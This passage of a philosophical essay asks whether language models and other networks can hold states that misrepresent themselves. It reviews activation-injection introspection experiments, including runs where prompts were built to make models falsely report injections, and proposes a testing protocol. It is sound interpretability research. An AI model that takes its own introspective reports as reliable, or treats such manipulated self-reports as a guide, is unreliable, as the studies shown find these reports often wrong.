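A better candidate for falsehood comes from Ferrara, who trained Qwen2.5 7B to report injections of pain, fear, joy, two topics and a random direction. On new tasks, the model named these directions correctly every time. When Ferrara injected sadness, which was not in the training, it answered "pain" every time, although "sadness" was one of the options. A similarly trained Llama model did the same in 80 per cent of trials.

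This wrong identification depends on the state, since other injections led to other answers. The claimed value, pain, differs from the actual one, so the word "pain" in the answer is plainly false. It is less clear whether an internal state is also false, because of the disjunction problem. Training never included sadness, so a state meaning "pain or sadness" would have earned the same rewards as one meaning "pain".

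### When only the prompt changes

In the experiments so far, nothing unusual happens on the clean runs. "Someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are therefore true on exactly the same runs, and we can't tell from any score which one a model is tracking. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added runs on which something unusual happens but nobody injects anything.

In these runs, the user's message begins with several lines telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept, can't stop thinking about it, and that nothing else matters. The message then explains that a researcher can inject thoughts and asks what the model detects. The prompt affects the activations, as any prompt does, but the experimenter doesn't alter them directly.

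In the *two-way design*, the model can answer only that there was an injection or that there wasn't. These are the rates at which three of the models reported one:

| Model | Clean run | Real injection | Prompt manipulation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B also detected real injections with few false alarms on clean runs, but they often reported the prompt manipulations as injections.

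Gemma's measured performance depends heavily on which runs we use for comparison. Against clean runs, it looks like a cautious detector that misses most injections but gives no false alarms. If we instead take the prompt-only runs as the runs without an injection, its false-alarm rate is 48.5 per cent and d′ is −1.23 − (−0.04), or about −1.2, which means it reports an injection more often when there is none than when there is one.

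One could object that the two-way design gives the model no good answer. Someone *has* tried to put a thought into its head, and "injected" may be the closer of the two options. The *three-way design* removes this difficulty by letting the model answer that there was an injection, a manipulation of the prompt, or neither. Here are the results for Llama 3.1 70B with one version of the question:

| What happened | Says neither | Says injection | Says prompt manipulation |
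|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Real injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt manipulation only | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, the model named the prompt as the cause almost as often as it reported an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that it can't reliably tell the two causes apart. With their main wording, the same model performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3 32B mostly chose "neither".

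The table offers weak evidence that the model can tell injections from prompt manipulations. When the model reported either kind of interference, it called the interference an injection 52 per cent of the time after a real injection and 38 per cent of the time after a prompt manipulation. The evidence is weak because the rates varied widely between concepts and the researchers had chosen the layer and strength at which the model did best.

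The injection's location may also have made the task harder. For Llama 3.1 70B, the best layer was layer 2 of 80. The vectors there are still close to those of the input words, so later layers may process an injected concept much like an extra word in the prompt. A model might be better at distinguishing an injection in its middle layers from anything the prompt could cause.

### "Injected" or "unusual"?

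Suppose a state inside Gemma causes it to report an injection on a run where only the prompt was unusual. The report is false. If the state means "someone altered my activations", the state is false too. But if it means "something is unusual", the state is true, and the mistake arises when Gemma puts it into words.

This is the same problem as the bacterium and the bar magnet, where the bacterium's magnets were right about the magnetic field and wrong about the oxygen. The state might also have a third content, such as "I keep coming back to apples", which would be true whether the apples came from a vector or from the prompt. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine self-monitor could represent what it is thinking without knowing where the thought came from. Failing the three-way test therefore doesn't show that a model has no states about its own states. Passing it wouldn't show that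 the model has them either, since a simple detector might pick up a recognisable trace left by the injection.

Singh and colleagues give the example of a simple detector that responds to the *norm* of a state, which is its length as a vector. Injections often make a vector longer. If the network becomes more likely to write "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds some length, its reports could be very accurate even though the detector responds only to length. To test for this, they propose looking at cases with a high norm but no intervention, and cases with an intervention but no high norm.

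A vector with two numbers is enough to show how this works. Suppose the limit is 8:

| Case | Vector | Length | Length detector | Intervention detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | (3, 4) | 5 | silent | silent |
| Usual injection | (6, 8) | 10 | responds | responds |
| Unusual input, no intervention | (8, 6) | 10 | responds | silent |
| Intervention that keeps the length | (5, 0) | 5 | silent | responds |

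An experiment with only the first two cases can't distinguish the detectors. A detector that responds to the untouched (8, 6) but not to the altered (5, 0) is tracking length.

Even then, we would not know for certain what the detector represents. Joan's belief that a small fox is a cat responds to a certain size and shape, but it is still a belief about a cat. Similarly, a state might represent an intervention but detect it by length. It would then be wrong about (8, 6), and also wrong about (5, 0) if being inactive meant "no intervention". If it represents only length, it is right both times. On accounts that base content on function, the answer depends on why the network has the detector.

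Training rewarded the reporter in Ferrara's first study for saying "detected" when there was an intervention, so the state behind that answer plausibly has the function of indicating one. If a long but untouched vector triggered that state, that would be a real error. The training used only one kind of intervention, though, so the state's content might be narrower than the word "detected" suggests. It is much harder to find a similar reason for assigning this content to a state in the ordinary assistant models. Preference training gave OLMo its ability to tell injection runs from clean ones, but no particular subject in the training pairs was necessary for this, and nothing suggests that the training scored the model on detecting interventions. It is therefore doubtful that whatever state lies behind these models' reports has the content "someone altered my activations".

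### Evidence against a simple detector

Zou and colleagues did something like half of the norm check. In their task, the model has to say which of ten words received an injection. When they replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length, the models claimed that a word had changed about as often as on clean runs. For Qwen3 4B, the rates were 3.4 per cent with random vectors and 3.3 per cent on clean runs, and for Llama 3.1 8B, 24.9 and 30 per cent.

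The vectors in this experiment were long, so adding the random ones must have produced long states. For example, adding a vector five times as long as the original state, at right angles to it, produces a state about 5.1 times as long as the original. A detector that responded only to length should therefore have responded to the random vectors. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what was injected, not only to the presence of an injection.

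This result counts against the simple norm detector. It also makes "someone altered my activations" less likely as the content, because the random vectors were alterations too, and they didn't make the models any more likely to report a change. It doesn't rule out a detector of *disruption*, since, as Ferrara points out, a random vector usually disrupts later processing less than a meaningful one of the same length.

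A detector can respond selectively to meaningful vectors without making the particular meaning available to the rest of the network. Such a detector is compatible with the finding that models name "apple" as the injected concept whatever that concept is.

The state might also be about the text rather than the network. An injection at word 6 might make later layers treat that word as out of place, so that the state means "word 6 is odd". Zou and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing one of the ten words with the concept word itself, or with a random word, and injecting nothing. The models named the replaced word's position on only 1 to 11 per cent of trials, so replacing a word didn't have the effect that an injection has. But the list already consisted of unrelated words, and one more may not have seemed odd. A paragraph about being obsessed with apples is a much stronger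 signal, which may be why the prompt manipulations misled Gemma so often.

### What would show that a state is about the network

Singh and colleagues suggest two other signs that a state is about the network's own processing. The first is that it generalises as its supposed content implies. A state meaning "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, whereas a state about one layer can respond to fewer. The second is that other parts of the network use the state as information about the network's processing, for example to hedge an answer or check it again. A strip made of two metals bends as the temperature changes, but there is little point in saying it represents temperature unless something uses it as a stand-in for temperature, as a thermostat does.

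There is limited evidence on both detecting the errors and deciding what they are about. Random vectors didn't lead to more reports of a change, and Ferrara's trained reporters mostly failed to name injections that were not in their training. Qwen2.5 7B's lower confidence after an intervention looks like a kind of hedging, but leakage could explain it.

Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspective access when the change arose inside the network, the report meets Lindsey's grounding and internality criteria, and the change doesn't translate directly into an answer. For the last condition, they cite their finding that models usually still answered "none" when they had information about an injection's position but the gate heads were set as on a clean run. On this view, anomaly detection could be the first stage of a longer process.

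Singh and colleagues use a stricter definition, reserving "introspection" for cases where one state represents something about another. They argue that every layer of a transformer responds to internal states, and that nobody says a model introspects when it uses those states to decide whether a film review is positive. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how to define introspection, and more experiments won't settle that part.

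The weaker claim may be enough to establish error. A state that means "something is unusual at one of these words" can be false, even if it doesn't represent researchers or injections. That content would be true in most of the prompt manipulations, so we can't count those as misrepresentations without settling what the state means. But when Zou and colleagues left all ten words untouched and gave the gate heads the values they have after an injection, the models often reported a change at one of the words. If the gate heads' outputs mean either "someone altered one of these words' states" or "something is unusual at one of these words", they were wrong on those runs.

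## Whether a false report shows a state that is false about itself

If the gate heads' outputs were wrong on Zou and colleagues' false-alarm runs, they were wrong about states at ten earlier positions, not about themselves. Most errors in these experiments are likewise about other states. In a transformer's forward pass, its single run through all the layers, information flows only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. Anything that represents an activation must therefore come after it. A written answer comes later still, because the model makes a new pass for each token.

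A false report therefore seems to be one state misrepresenting another. It could also be a state misrepresenting itself, depending on how much of the network we count as one state.

### How much of a network is one state?

If a state is one vector, at one layer and one position, the router heads that Zou and colleagues redirected misrepresent a different state, which is the structure Rosenthal's higher-order theory describes. A vector could still misrepresent itself, because the residual stream can hold both a pattern and a claim about that pattern, as in (6, 2, 9). But none of the experiments described so far has found such a pair in a language model.

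We could instead count a whole forward pass as one state, including the vectors at every layer and position. The router heads and the altered word would then be parts of the same state, and one part would misrepresent another, so Kriegel's account of a conscious state may fit. But this makes self-misrepresentation too easy to find. A pass contains everything the network computes in response to an input, so the pass would misrepresent itself whenever one layer misrepresented another.

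Recurrent networks, whose units feed back into each other, offer something in between. Some of them run until their values stop changing. Suppose *a* is the strength of an ocean pattern, and *r* is a number that another part of the network subtracts from *a* to remove the pattern. At each step the network updates both:

new *a* = 3 + *r*/3

new *r* = 1.5 × *a*

The values settle at *a* = 6 and *r* = 9, so the pattern represents its strength as 9 when it is 6. If we cut the connection from *r* to *a*, *a* falls to 3 and *r* to 4.5. If we change the 1.5 to 1, which makes the representation accurate, both settle at 4.5. It seems natural to call this pattern one state, since neither part would have its value without the other. Ordinary transformers don't settle like this, although each word they output becomes input to the next pass.

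### When two parts make one state

On Kriegel's account, the parts of a complex must be joined by a relation they could exist without. He argues that representation doesn't qualify, because M* would not be the state it is if it didn't represent M◊. He also suggests that occurring in the same head at about the same time is too weak a relation to join them. By the same reasoning, two parts of a network don't form one state just because they belong to the same pass or because one represents the other.

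A connection isn't enough either, since every layer is connected to the next. The added causal powers that Kriegel expects from integration are also too broad a criterion, because any two connected layers already do things together that neither could do alone.

In the settled pattern, each part helps to sustain the other, which suggests a possible standard for counting parts as one state. If we briefly push *a* from 6 to 7, *r* rises in response, and then both return to their old values. In a forward pass, a change to layer 21 can't affect layer 20. This standard would therefore keep connected layers from counting as one state, but it would also exclude everything else in a single forward pass.

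Kriegel's description of integration suggests a looser standard. He counts any process in which a single state that encompasses two others supersedes them. In a transformer, a layer might combine the pattern and the claim into a new code, which later layers use instead of the originals. An experimenter could check this by deleting the originals once the new code has appeared, which should make no difference. Many connected layers would fail this test, because earlier material stays in the residual stream, where later layers can still read it. The new code would also have to keep the pattern's actual strength distinct from its claimed strength. If it merged them into one number, Levine's objection would apply, because no part of the code could be wrong about another.

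By either standard, Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, built a clear case of two states. They trained a small network to recognise digits and copied the values of its five hidden units into a second network. The second network learned to reproduce all 35 values in the first, including its inputs and outputs. At first it learned more slowly than the digit network, but after 50 to 100 rounds of training, it was better at reproducing the digit network's state than the digit network was at naming digits. Whenever it got a value wrong, it misrepresented the digit network. But it sent nothing back, so the digit network would have behaved the same way without it. Treating the two networks as one system would not make these errors self-misrepresentation.

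### Networks that predict their own activations

Premakumar and colleagues came closer to the single-state case, because their network predicts its own activations, and training can change both the predictions and the activations. But the final layer predicts the activations of an earlier layer, so if each layer is a separate state, one state is still predicting another.

The predictions are also not used by any later part of the network, and the researchers removed them before measuring its complexity. Training may give a prediction its content, but an error in it would not affect how the network classifies the current image or review. In the film-review network, the final layer was linear and took as input the same layer it had to predict. It could have made every prediction exact by copying that layer's values, which would hardly amount to the network modeling itself.

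Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has a related method called *latent self-prediction*. As *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it, an encoder turns the current situation and action into an internal vector, and a predictor uses that vector to predict the next one:

loss = (predicted next vector − actual next vector)²

The encoder and the predictor train together, so here too the prediction error can fall because the vectors become easier to predict. Each vector is also about the next vector rather than itself.

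In *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026), extra units learn what activity to expect from the network, and training penalises activity outside the expected range. Learning the main task keeps shifting the activity, so the paper predicts that the penalty will level off instead of falling indefinitely. Such a mismatch may not be an error in the expectation. A thermostat set to 20 degrees isn't wrong when the room is at 17, because the setting is a target for the room's temperature. If the expected range is likewise a target, activity outside it misses the target but doesn't make the expectation false. To call a self-prediction false, we need evidence that it is meant to match the activations, and not only to serve as a target for them.

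The best evidence of this kind comes from Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*. Geiping trained language models to answer questions about their own processing. The models contain *mixture-of-experts* layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. For example, a model might be asked which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat" in an earlier message. Because training changes the routing, Geiping took the correct answer from the same pass that the model was learning from. Where the routing shifted during training, the trained models mostly reported the new expert rather than the old one.

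Training may also have made the routing easier to report. But probes could read the models' hidden states about as well after training as before, so there was no sign that the networks had become easier to read in general.

The main model has 32 experts in each of these layers. When Geiping trained it only to name the top expert, it was right 70.5 per cent of the time in conversation, compared with 19 per cent for a lookup table of the most common answer for each word and layer. The model was still wrong about its own routing nearly 30 per cent of the time, although nobody had tampered with it. Some of the other scores are much less informative because the lookup table did almost as well. When asked how probable the next word looked at an intermediate layer, the model scored 78.1 per cent and the lookup table scored 76.5.

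The routing errors are good candidates for ordinary misrepresentation because training rewarded answers that matched the routing, the answers generally depend on the routing, and some of them are false. But the questions concern earlier tokens, so here too one state would be misrepresenting another state rather than itself. Geiping requires that the reported state exist independently of the report and that reporting not change it. A vector that represents its own full length, like (3, 4, z), cannot meet that requirement, because z is both the report and part of the length it reports.

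*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* describes a simulated network that uses its predictions about itself. The network disabled some of its 24 components, singly and in pairs, and learned to predict the effects of alterations it hadn't tried. Its average error was 0.0138, compared with 0.0740 when the experiment shuffled which effect belonged to which pair. It could then use the predictions to choose how to alter its own structure, and it chose better with them than at random. It learned to recognise components that back each other up, but it didn't reliably recognise components that work only together. Its predictions about itself were therefore wrong or incomplete in a way that could affect what it did. However, they were about how the network is built, not about an activation pattern.

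### Removing a self-model

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built small agents that move around a simulated grid and decide which of two cues they saw. On half the trials, they also report their confidence, and confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet that wins or loses a point. Each agent has a shared workspace, which stores information about the cue, and a *self-model*, which summarises the workspace and the agent's intended action. The agent uses the workspace to make its decision, but its confidence comes only from the self-model.

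When Phua replaced the self-model's output with zeros, the agents' accuracy fell only from 88.5 to 88.2 per cent, but their confidence no longer distinguished right decisions from wrong ones. An agent had been more confident in a correct decision than in an incorrect one 92 per cent of the time, and this fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. Phua compares this to *blindsight*, in which people respond better than chance to things they are not aware of seeing.

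The wiring made a result like this inevitable, because the self-model was the only source of information for the confidence value. Without it, confidence stayed at about 0.54 whatever happened. That is far below the agents' real accuracy, but it is a loss of information rather than a false claim. A value that never varies fails Lindsey's grounding criterion, which requires a report to depend on the state it describes.

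Phua also disabled the workspace and left the self-model running. Confidence became uninformative, and the agents declined to bet on 13.6 per cent of trials, up from 4.4 per cent. The self-model could instead have kept producing high confidence with nothing to monitor, much as a higher-order state might represent a visual state that doesn't exist. The agents did still bet on most trials, and if they were only guessing by then, many of those bets expressed unfounded confidence.

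Phua replaced the self-model's contents with noise and also permuted them, and both reduced the confidence to chance. But an average over many trials doesn't show whether a particular false content produces a particular false confidence. To make the self-model false and not just uninformative, an experimenter could copy its contents from a trial the agent got right into one it got wrong. If the agent's confidence rose, one part of the agent would be misrepresenting another part's decision. The confidence is only partly about the agent, though, because whether a decision is right also depends on the cue.

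### Agents that check their own messages

In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of agents to exchange information. Each agent has a private number that its partner needs to know. It can send one of six symbols, which carries a small penalty, or stay silent. One step later, the agent receives an echo of its own message, which the simulation replaces with a random symbol a quarter of the time.

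The agents learned to speak again after a wrong echo. When Wu and Xiao changed only the echo, the partner still received the right message, but the sender became 23 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step. The sender's internal signal was false in these cases if it means "my message went wrong", but true if it means "the echo differs from what I meant to send". Speaking again has a drawback and helps only if the partner needs the message, which supports the first reading.

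The response depends on the agent's own current message. In one control, the echo line carried the agent's message from a different episode, and changing it had almost no effect. In a second control, both agents' messages arrived in random order without labels. Changing an agent's own message then raised its probability of speaking by 23.5 percentage points, while changing its partner's message raised it by 7, so the agents had largely learned to tell which message was theirs.

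Wu and Xiao also argue that an agent's internal state records what it meant to send rather than what it sent. A probe recovered the intended symbol from that state every time, but the transmitted symbol only 74.7 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent computes its message from that same state before any corruption occurs, so the state could hardly lack the intended symbol or contain the corrupted one. The control experiments are better evidence that the agent compares the echo with its own message.

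The comparison requires a memory of the message to survive into the next step, so the memory and the mismatch signal may well be in the same vector. If an experimenter altered the memory after the message was sent, a correct echo should trigger a false alarm. But this would be another altered record, like the one Lindsey created by injecting "bread". The memory would misrepresent an earlier state of the network, not the vector that contains it.

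### A proposed protocol

The following proposed protocol for looking for a state that is wrong about itself combines Harding's test and Lindsey's criteria with the conditions for error.

1. *Choose a property that the state could be wrong about and that an experimenter can measure.* The strength of a pattern is suitable, but the existence of the state is not. The property must also belong to the vector that contains the claim, at the moment when later layers use the claim. Otherwise, an error would show only that one state is wrong about another.

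2. *Find the part that encodes the claim, and the reader that uses it.* Probes can suggest candidates, but the experimenter then has to change the candidate and check that later layers respond as if the property had a different value.

3. *Vary the fact and the claim separately, after the network has written the claim.* In the vector (6, 2, 6), that means changing the first number on one run and the third on another. If later layers subtract the third number both times, we have produced two misrepresentations, and a correcting intervention of Harding's kind should repair the output. If they subtract the new first number instead, they may be reading the pattern directly, or the claim's content may follow the fact, as Kidd's rule would require.

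4. *Look for errors on ordinary inputs.* Finding some would answer the objection that tampering deprives a state of its content. Finding none would leave open that the state can err but rarely does. The claim must also depend on the fact. Geiping cites a warning by Morris and Plunkett that a model can report a state accurately by a parallel route which bypasses that state. If changing the fact before the network writes the claim makes no difference to the claim, even its correct values may come from such a route.

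5. *Test rival contents.* Geiping's models provide an example. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on whether the computer processes one conversation or several at once, can change which of two nearly equal experts comes first. In these cases the models usually named one of the two, but did no better than guessing between them. If a state behind such an answer means "this expert came first", it is sometimes false. If it means only "this expert was at or near the top", it is true. An experimenter would have to find out whether anything in the network depends on the finer distinction. If nothing does, the apparent error may lie only in our translation.

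6. *Test whether the fact and the claim belong to one state.* In a recurrent network, we can push one part away from its settled value and see whether the other helps to restore it. In a transformer, we can look for a combined code that later layers use in place of both parts. A positive result would support a structure like Kriegel's, in which the whole state is wrong about itself because one part is wrong about another. If the test is negative, the error found in the earlier steps is still real, but a higher-order theorist could describe it just as well as a mistake by one state about another.
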